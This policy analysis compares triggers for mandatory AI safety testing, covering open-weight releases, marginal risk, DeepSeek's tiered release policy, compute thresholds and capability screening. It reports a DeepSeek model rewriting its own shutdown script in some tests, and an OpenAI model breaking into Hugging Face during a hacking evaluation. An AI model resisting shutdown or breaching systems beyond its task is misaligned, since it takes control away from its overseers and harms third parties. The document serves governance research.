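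Testing still has benefits. A hospital can use a model that has passed a test, and outside scrutiny works better when researchers have a published result to check. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, makes a more direct case for the American exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). Oktenli argues that people start altering an open model as soon as it is released, so a government test of the original could be obsolete within days yet still falsely reassure users. Oktenli would instead test systems where people use them, along with their tools and network access.

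That would work for a bank's own AI agent but not for a criminal's, because criminals don't submit their systems for testing. Evaluators can partly address the problem of altered versions by fine-tuning the original for harmful tasks before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This gives a rough estimate of what later versions could do. The estimate may be too low, because attackers have years to find better methods while evaluators have weeks, but the test is still worth running if regulators leave a safety margin.

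### Amodei's reply and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, responded by accusing it of using safety to protect its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

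Amodei wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to it.

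Amodei agrees with the letter about access and competition but not about safety. He doesn't think open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw the same day, so defenders may benefit from open models in cybersecurity even if they don't in biology, which is a good reason to judge each kind of danger separately.

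Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means getting rules written in its own favour. The simplest version of the charge is that only large companies can afford the tests. Mishcon de Reya thinks exempting less capable models is the right answer, but doesn't think AI companies should set the threshold alone. A government could also pay for the tests.

Even if every developer takes the same test, Anthropic can pass by adding safeguards to its service, while a developer that publishes weights can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. As models become more capable, equal testing could therefore push the best ones into closed services like Anthropic's. That would benefit Anthropic, but the same shift would follow from an honest measurement of risk, so the company's interest doesn't prove that the rule is wrong.

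The letter's supporters also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out computers, and DoorDash, which also signed, uses Chinese models. Fortune (2026) asked whether the companies' support for keeping Chinese models available was genuine. Since both sides stand to gain, their motives don't help much in deciding which rule is better.

### Marginal risk

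Another argument for lighter treatment is that a new open model may add little danger if attackers can already get something similar. Marginal risk is the extra harm that a release causes compared with the harm that would happen without it. Suppose *A* is everything attackers can already use, including other models, and *H*(*A*) is the harm to expect from it. The marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is then

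*H*(*A* with *m* added) − *H*(*A*)

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this standard in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They found that much of the research on the dangers of open models hadn't compared the models with existing tools, such as web search. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds almost no risk if a library book explains it too. OpenAI used similar reasoning for gpt-oss. A version that OpenAI had deliberately made dangerous did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests, but not by enough to change much.

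A comparison between an open model and the existing alternative has to include how easily people can misuse the alternative. If the only similar model is a closed one that resists most attacks and whose provider bans suspicious users, releasing an open model could add a lot of risk even if the two are equally capable.

A bigger weakness appears when many developers release models one after another. In a made-up example, an attacker using the best available open model has a 10% chance of breaking into a small company. A law blocks any release that would raise this chance by more than 3 percentage points. Over two years, 12 developers each publish a model that raises it by 2.5 points. Every release is legal, but together they raise the attacker's chance to 40%.

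The law fails because each release becomes part of *A*, the baseline for the next one. Limiting the marginal risk of each release doesn't limit their sum, which is the harm at the end minus the harm at the beginning, because the intermediate steps cancel out.

Something like this happened in 2026. K3 came out the month after GLM-5.2 and got further in the simulated network attack, and by September Zhipu's newest open model was reportedly about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. These measurements aren't directly comparable, and none of them measures harm, but the baseline clearly moved a long way in a few months. Open models also follow closely behind closed ones. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from aicentral, reports that in June the research group Epoch AI put the gap at about four months.

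One remedy is to compare each release with what was available on a fixed date, but that comparison becomes less realistic as defences improve and other dangerous models spread. A limit on total danger avoids this problem. However, if an equally dangerous model were already available everywhere, blocking a new one would achieve little, and its developer could fairly complain.

Whichever limit a government chooses, marginal risk can't justify exempting a model from testing, because nobody knows how much risk the model adds until someone measures it. Marginal risk can help the government decide what to do with the test results.

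### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that combines a marginal comparison with absolute limits. The policy treats DeepSeek's hosted service and downloadable weights as separate releases, so clearing a model for the website doesn't automatically clear it for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The company assesses each model in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area it compares its model with the strongest open-weight model at the time and with the leading closed models, then assigns the model to one of three tiers.

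| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

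Because each area has its own tiers, a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at biology would still face the strictest conditions. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that all candidates for open release must also be tested without the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers.

About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would have greatly understated how often the downloaded model might do this. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia's result seems to be at least some evidence that it does.

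DeepSeek's comparison with the strongest open model has a weakness, which is that the baseline moves. If a less careful competitor publishes a more dangerous model, a DeepSeek model that would have been in L2 drops to L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis. The red lines limit total danger only for models in the higher tiers.

DeepSeek also decides for itself whether a model meets the conditions. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee has at least seven members, from departments such as security, law and product, and invites outside experts when necessary. The policy separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them. But it relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the strongest models. Nobody outside the company can force it to follow the policy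 when a competitor is about to release a better model.

Beijing might eventually impose something similar. In July, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thought China might come to consider the strongest models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

### Who should be tested, and how strictly

A trigger that covered every open-weight model would be unworkable. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, far more than the few specialist evaluators could examine, and nearly all of them are harmless. The trigger would also miss the models that were best at hacking in summer 2026, which were closed, including the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

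Exempting open models causes the opposite error, since it leaves out GLM-5.2 and K3 however dangerous they are. It also creates a bad incentive, because a company could avoid the test by publishing the weights on the first day instead of running the model as a service first, as Moonshot did with K3.

Form of release is more useful for deciding what counts as a pass than as a trigger for testing. If a government set one limit on acceptable risk for all models, evaluators would measure a closed model's risk with the developer's safeguards in place, allowing for jailbreaks and possible theft of the weights. They would measure an open model's risk after removing the safeguards. The same model could then pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. This is stricter for open models only to the extent that publication makes a model more dangerous, so the difference will shrink if researchers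 find safeguards that users can't remove.

There is also a case for testing open models at a lower threshold, as Tse and colleagues recommend, because a mistake about an open model can't be undone. But a lower threshold would mean more needless tests, and open models are expensive to test properly because evaluators have to attack them with fine-tuning as well as prompts. So the threshold should be only somewhat lower, and it should still depend on capability.

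Under any of these rules, the developer would have to declare before testing whether it plans to publish the weights. If it changed its mind later, the model would need a second approval, as under DeepSeek's policy. Moonshot would have needed one approval before launching K3 as a service and another before posting the weights eleven days later. Since the preliminary assessment of hacking alone took a week, a proper test for open release would probably have delayed the posting of the weights.

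## Training compute as the trigger

A developer has to arrange the computing power to train a model months before releasing it, so training compute is one of the first things a regulator can learn about the model. The European Union, California and New York all use it to decide which models their rules cover, and the US federal government did too for a while.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is

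*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from the way training works. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes roughly four more operations.

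Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, while 20 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but nobody would expect it to become dangerous at that point.

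*N* covers only the parameters that are active for a given token. Many recent models use only a small part of the network for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token. It was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure more than 30 times too high.

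According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 contain worked examples, including a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission gives its compute as 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, exactly what the formula predicts. An annex (European Commission, 2025) also sets out a hardware-based method, in which the developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a model whose compute is estimated in good faith at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> could be above the threshold.

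The formula works best for pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates many attempts at each task, and the developer has to add that computation from its own records.

### Four thresholds and the duties they start

| Rule | Compute threshold | Revenue condition | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
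| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | All developers: publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents. Large ones: also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |
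| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans, protection of the weights and safety-test results to the government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold or the developer expects it to. The notice has to include the compute estimate and the method used to produce it.

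Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law of July 2026, delayed other parts of the Act but not these duties, according to the National Law Review. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

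Of the four, only the EU's comes close to the kind of testing law this comparison is about. California requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and to publish a summary of the results, but the developers choose the tests. The Biden order collected information, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### Revenue conditions

California's heavier duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold.

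Revenue is a sensible guide to which companies can afford lawyers and evaluators, but it has little to do with how dangerous their models are. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in 2025 with no product to sell. If a company like that trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, California would exempt it from the safety framework requirement for lack of revenue.

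The revenue condition works particularly badly for open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from people who run it on their own computers, so its revenue can stay low however many people do so. An independent start-up could therefore stay below the threshold, but a company in the Alibaba group could not, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

### Why legislators chose compute

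Training compute has the advantages of being known early and of being easier to agree on, since two people with the same records should get roughly the same figure, while two teams measuring a model's hacking skill may get different results.

A compute threshold also spares small firms without anyone having to define "small". The run of 10,000 chips for 30 days takes 7.2 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $14 million. Training with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $140 million, so a university laboratory will not reach that level unintentionally.

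Another argument for using training compute is that it is practical to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises other researchers' argument that governments can detect large training runs, which need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, and can restrict access to the chips, as American export controls already do. Training data and algorithms are much easier to hide.

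A compute threshold can be useful without measuring danger precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one of the fuller defences of the idea, recommends using compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Even this use depends on dangerous models being above the threshold.

### Leading models below 10<sup>26</sup>

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). These models, some of which set new records, therefore fall below the American state thresholds. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN quotes Kaplan as saying that many of them used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

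In California, a model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is not a "frontier model", so the law doesn't require its developer to publish a report when releasing it. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. A less careful company with equally efficient methods could release its models without them.

Vladimir Nesov, replying on the same forum, points out that the disclosure is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If so, the threshold still covers the models that worried governments most in 2026, at least in their first versions. Nesov also considers a hypothetical case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and Anthropic's newer methods are about three times as efficient, so 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would now be enough to match it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most leading models, though "considerably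 less" leaves unclear how far below 10<sup>26</sup> they are.

Kaplan was writing about a different measure, pre-training loss, which is how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories pace themselves by it. Kaplan's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149.

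Laws that count all training compute include reinforcement learning, so they are less exposed to this problem than a limit on loss would be. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment risks. Limiting any other single source of ability would probably lead developers to rely more on the rest.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

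The best-known recent estimate of how quickly training is becoming more efficient comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they needed models that differed in size but not in method, and found three suitable families, all of them generations of Meta's Llama. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. If ability stays constant, the compute needed for it therefore falls each year by a factor of

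*e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>26</sup> / 6<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. That drops below 10<sup>25</sup> after ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.28 years (15 months). A developer could then match a model that only just crosses California's threshold while staying below the EU's lower one.

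The figure of six is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, depending on which Llama family they used for *k*. At 50-fold, the threshold would last seven months instead of 15. A second calculation, which followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, gave a factor of nine, or about 13 months. They also left out distilled models because a stronger teacher distorts the relationship between compute and ability, but a regulator can't exclude those models.

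A single rate probably does not apply to models of every size, either. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In one hypothetical example, a method saves 10% at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP four times as efficient. If real methods behave like that, small models will catch up with last year's largest models more slowly than the average rate suggests.

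As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore require needless tests of more models that are now ordinary, and also miss more of the efficient new models that reach the capabilities that once justified the threshold with less compute.

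### Ability from other sources

A model can also become more capable in ways that add little to its training compute. The clearest case is distillation. Suppose a developer obtains 10 billion tokens of answers from a strong model that uses 500 billion parameters per token. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter, since there is no backward pass, so generating the answers takes 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on them takes another 6 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The total is less than a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold, even when it includes the computation for producing synthetic data, as the AI Act's preamble says it should. Training the strong model took far more computation, but someone else did that.

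If the American agencies are right about Moonshot's use of Claude, the compute figure for Kimi K3 understates the work behind its abilities.

The second source is existing models. Developers can save much of the compute needed to train a model from scratch by training a published model further, merging several, or enlarging a small network and continuing to train it.

The third is computation at run time. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time, with no further training. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, so the figure would be lower. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success wherever an attacker can retry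 freely, such as when looking for a flaw in a copy of a program.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that relies heavily on repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, and run-time computation can replace training only up to a point, because more attempts don't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving. None of the four rules in the table counts run-time computation, which would be hard to include because it depends on the user and isn't known before release.

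Penalties for deliberate evasion would not solve the problem, because most developers use these methods simply to get good models for less money.

### Whose compute counts

A legislature that sets a compute threshold must decide whether the computation used to train a base model counts towards the total for models derived from it. If it doesn't count, a company can take a model just under the threshold and add nearly as much training again without the result being covered. If it always counts, anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, even briefly, becomes responsible for another covered model.

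The Commission's guidelines address the second problem by setting a compute threshold for modifications. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the 100-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

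Cursor's Composer 2 would easily pass that test, since Cursor says the base model, Kimi K2.5, supplied only about a quarter of the compute. If K2.5 took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the finished product took around 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which would put the American product above the EU's threshold and its Chinese base model below it.

California's definition leaves a gap when one company builds on another's model. It counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when deciding whether a model is covered, but the duties fall on a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Suppose one company uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a base model and publishes it, and a second uses another 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train it further. The resulting model is a frontier model because its training took 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>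 FLOP in total, but neither company has used enough compute to have any duties for it.

### Self-reported figures

Developers report their own training compute, whatever the rule counts toward it. Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures in the American, British or European arrangements.

Outsiders can sometimes roughly estimate a model's training compute. With an open-weight model, they can read *N* from the published files but have to guess *D*. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used to train Kimi K3. If it used 30 trillion tokens, K3 is above the EU's threshold as long as it uses more than about 56 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

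Developers of closed models usually keep both numbers secret, and even good estimates can be badly wrong. Nesov had guessed that training Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but concluded after Kaplan's post that several of them were probably below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

Cloud companies' billing records could provide a better check, since they already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from such records with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A developer can also evade this check by splitting a run between providers or using its own data centre. Chips that securely count their own operations would make evasion harder, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years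 to come into wide use.

Self-reporting is probably adequate for a company like Google or Anthropic, because a false report would be a serious legal risk for little gain. It is much weaker for a foreign developer that has no office in the regulator's country and doesn't mind losing access to that country's market.

### Moving the threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that legislators can update them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, or add other indicators, through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

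Almost everyone who wants the EU to change its threshold wants it raised. France and Germany pushed for that in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold "outdated" (Euronews, 2025). A change also has independent support. Bertuzzi named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among experts who favoured a revision, together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption, and Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues for 10<sup>26</sup> with regular reviews. By April 2026, when tens of models were about to cross the threshold, the Commission still hadn't committed itself (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

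A higher threshold would reduce the number of needless tests. But according to Kaplan's figures, raising it to 10<sup>26</sup> would also remove the automatic presumption from most 2026 Claude models.

Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to catch about 14 to 16 models a year, which evaluators could handle. It has the same drawback as raising a threshold by hand, because it rises with the largest training runs while the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability falls.

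To keep catching the same ability, a legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold. At a factor of six a year, 10<sup>26</sup> would become 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year, 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two and 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> after three. By then it would cover a model with 5 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of training data, small enough to run on a good laptop. If Davidson is right about scale, the threshold is likely to need lowering more slowly for models that small. Defences also improve, so some abilities become less dangerous over time. Even so, no legislature is likely to keep lowering a threshold nearly this fast while the number of models above it multiplies.

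### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends a more modest use of compute, as a first filter, which Bommasani and colleagues also accept. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator before training ends and submit the model for evaluation. Compute suits this role because it gives early warning of the largest projects. The next big jump in ability may well come from one of those, even if cheaper copies follow a year later.

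A compute threshold works badly if models below it are presumed safe. One partial remedy is a lower threshold for models with a dangerous speciality, such as the 10<sup>23</sup> operations that Biden's executive order set for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. But this approach only covers specialities that legislators anticipate, and a general-purpose model that happens to be good at biology wouldn't meet the order's definition.

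The other remedy is the EU's power to designate a model below the compute threshold based on its capabilities. The Commission or its scientific panel has to learn about the model first, and a developer whose model stays under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has no duty to notify anyone that the model might be dangerous. If the model is closed, the first sign of danger might be an incident. The panel can download and test an open-weight model, but only after its public release.

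## Measured capability as the trigger

A developer can build a dangerous model without crossing a compute threshold, so an alternative is to require testing based on the model's measured capabilities. A capability trigger would treat a small distilled model and a very large one alike if both could hack into a bank, regardless of their origin. Its weakness is that it relies on measurement, and a developer that wants to avoid mandatory testing has a reason to prefer a low score.

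### Absolute, relative and general thresholds

A model meets an absolute threshold if it can do a specified dangerous task, and a relative threshold if it is within a set distance of the best model. A general benchmark score combines results on ordinary skills such as mathematics and coding. Using it as a trigger assumes that a model good at those skills is probably also good at dangerous tasks.

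Most capability thresholds in use come from safety frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) use absolute thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses absolute thresholds and a relative one, and the EU AI Act uses its compute figure as a proxy for a relative definition.

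| Threshold | Kind | A model meets it if | What the developer then has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical, hacking | Absolute | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal | Guard against severe harm during development as well as after release |
| Google: cyber uplift level 1 | Absolute | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm "at severe scale" | Make a documented safety case and protect the weights |
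| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Absolute | It significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use them | Maintain filters against misuse and security for the weights |
| Anthropic: new risk analysis | Relative | It is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public | Publish an analysis of the new model |
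| EU AI Act: high-impact capabilities | Relative | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks |

Absolute thresholds are the most direct measure of danger. Some also use a fixed baseline: Google compares the help a model gives attackers with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapons assumes that the best available models are those from 2023. A competitor's reckless release therefore doesn't raise the baseline, though it would under a rule based on marginal risk.

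It is hard to judge whether test results meet a threshold written in words. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra, which it had not yet released, was its first model to reach Critical in hacking. Experts had tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both, and it chained the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer once somebody opened a web page. OpenAI had to judge whether success against these targets amounted to "many" critical systems. It decided against its own interest, since it had delayed parts of the release, but a company fighting a legal duty could have argued the other way. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

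A company can also rewrite its own threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the top level. Most of the framework dates from 2023, so a revision was probably due. But a law that relied only on developers' thresholds would let them decide which of their models it covered.

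A relative threshold is easier to define, but it tracks the leading model rather than the danger. Suppose a law covers any model less than a year behind the best. By the summer of 2027, a new open model with the same hacking skill as Mythos Preview had in April 2026 might be more than a year behind, and nobody would have to test it. It could still attack any network that Mythos Preview could have attacked, unless the owners had since fixed the flaws. Brundage and colleagues also point out that if general scores stopped rising, a threshold set in months would cover very few systems, because last year's best score would be almost as high as this year's.

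Whether the trigger covers open-weight models depends almost entirely on how far behind the leading models a model can be and still require testing. UK AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a one-year limit would cover them and a three-month limit would exempt them all. DeepSeek's release policy partly avoids this problem by also comparing each model with the strongest open one.

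### A general score in practice

The most detailed proposal for a general score comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service. They wanted a way to decide which models match the most advanced ones. They took the scores of more than 30 models on four public benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum which best captures how the models differ. The result was

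score = 2.60 *K* + 3.27 *S* + 2.30 *M* + 1.98 *P* − 5.25

where *K* is the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), *S* on GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), *M* on the hardest level of MATH, and *P* on HumanEval (short programming tasks). The regulator then picks a reference model on the borderline and uses its score as the threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99. A model with 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-diamond, 55% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval gets 1.25, so it counts as having high-impact capabilities.

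Two people who test the same model with the same instructions should get nearly the same score, which no expert assessment of hacking can guarantee. But none of the four benchmarks includes a hacking task, and because the score is a sum, a poor result in programming can offset an unusually good one in biology. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that a set of benchmarks is only as general as its contents, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act sets a harder standard, that thresholds and benchmarks should strongly predict risk as well as ability.

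### Testing a model to learn whether it needs a test

A capability trigger seems circular, because no one can tell whether the law requires a model to be tested until they have the test result. Giving every model the full test would avoid this problem, but the trigger would then no longer determine which models are tested.

Full tests are slow. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Zhipu released the model. OpenAI took 25 days to conclude that Astra had reached Critical after first suspecting it. Testing the most capable models can also be dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, and OpenAI now plans to give outside testers a list of security controls for high-risk work.

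The usual solution is to screen many models cheaply and fully test only the few that are flagged. Hobbhahn and colleagues divide this process into three steps, with illustrative thresholds. Models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro need no further testing. The rest take two more benchmarks, and those that score below 40% on GPQA-diamond and below 45% on MATH are also cleared. Only the remaining models take the expensive tests, in which they work as agents on real software problems. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive for screening if it costs more than about $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days.

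Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes an internal two-stage process of this kind. Microsoft screens every model that falls under the European, Californian or New York laws, and every model that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the base model's compute. The screen uses benchmarks of general skills, including reasoning, software engineering and tool use. Microsoft runs it during and after pre-training, after the later stages of training, and before release. A model that performs at the frontier goes on to a deeper assessment, in which evaluators measure dangerous abilities directly and may fine-tune the model to bring them out. Microsoft's capability test begins with a compute trigger because those laws rely on one. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, would add models intended for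 high-risk uses, whatever their scores.

A screen reduces the work of testing models to decide which ones must be tested, but somebody still has to run the screen on every model. The burden is limited because most developers already run MMLU-Pro and similar benchmarks to advertise their models, and a law could require them to report the results.

Another approach is to presume that a model is covered until a test clears it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused some work on the model without waiting for the remaining tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had already reported that OpenAI was planning as if each new model could reach High, the level below Critical. A legal presumption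 of this kind would suit a handful of rich companies at the frontier, but it would be absurd for a university that publishes 30 small models a year.

### How many models a screen misses

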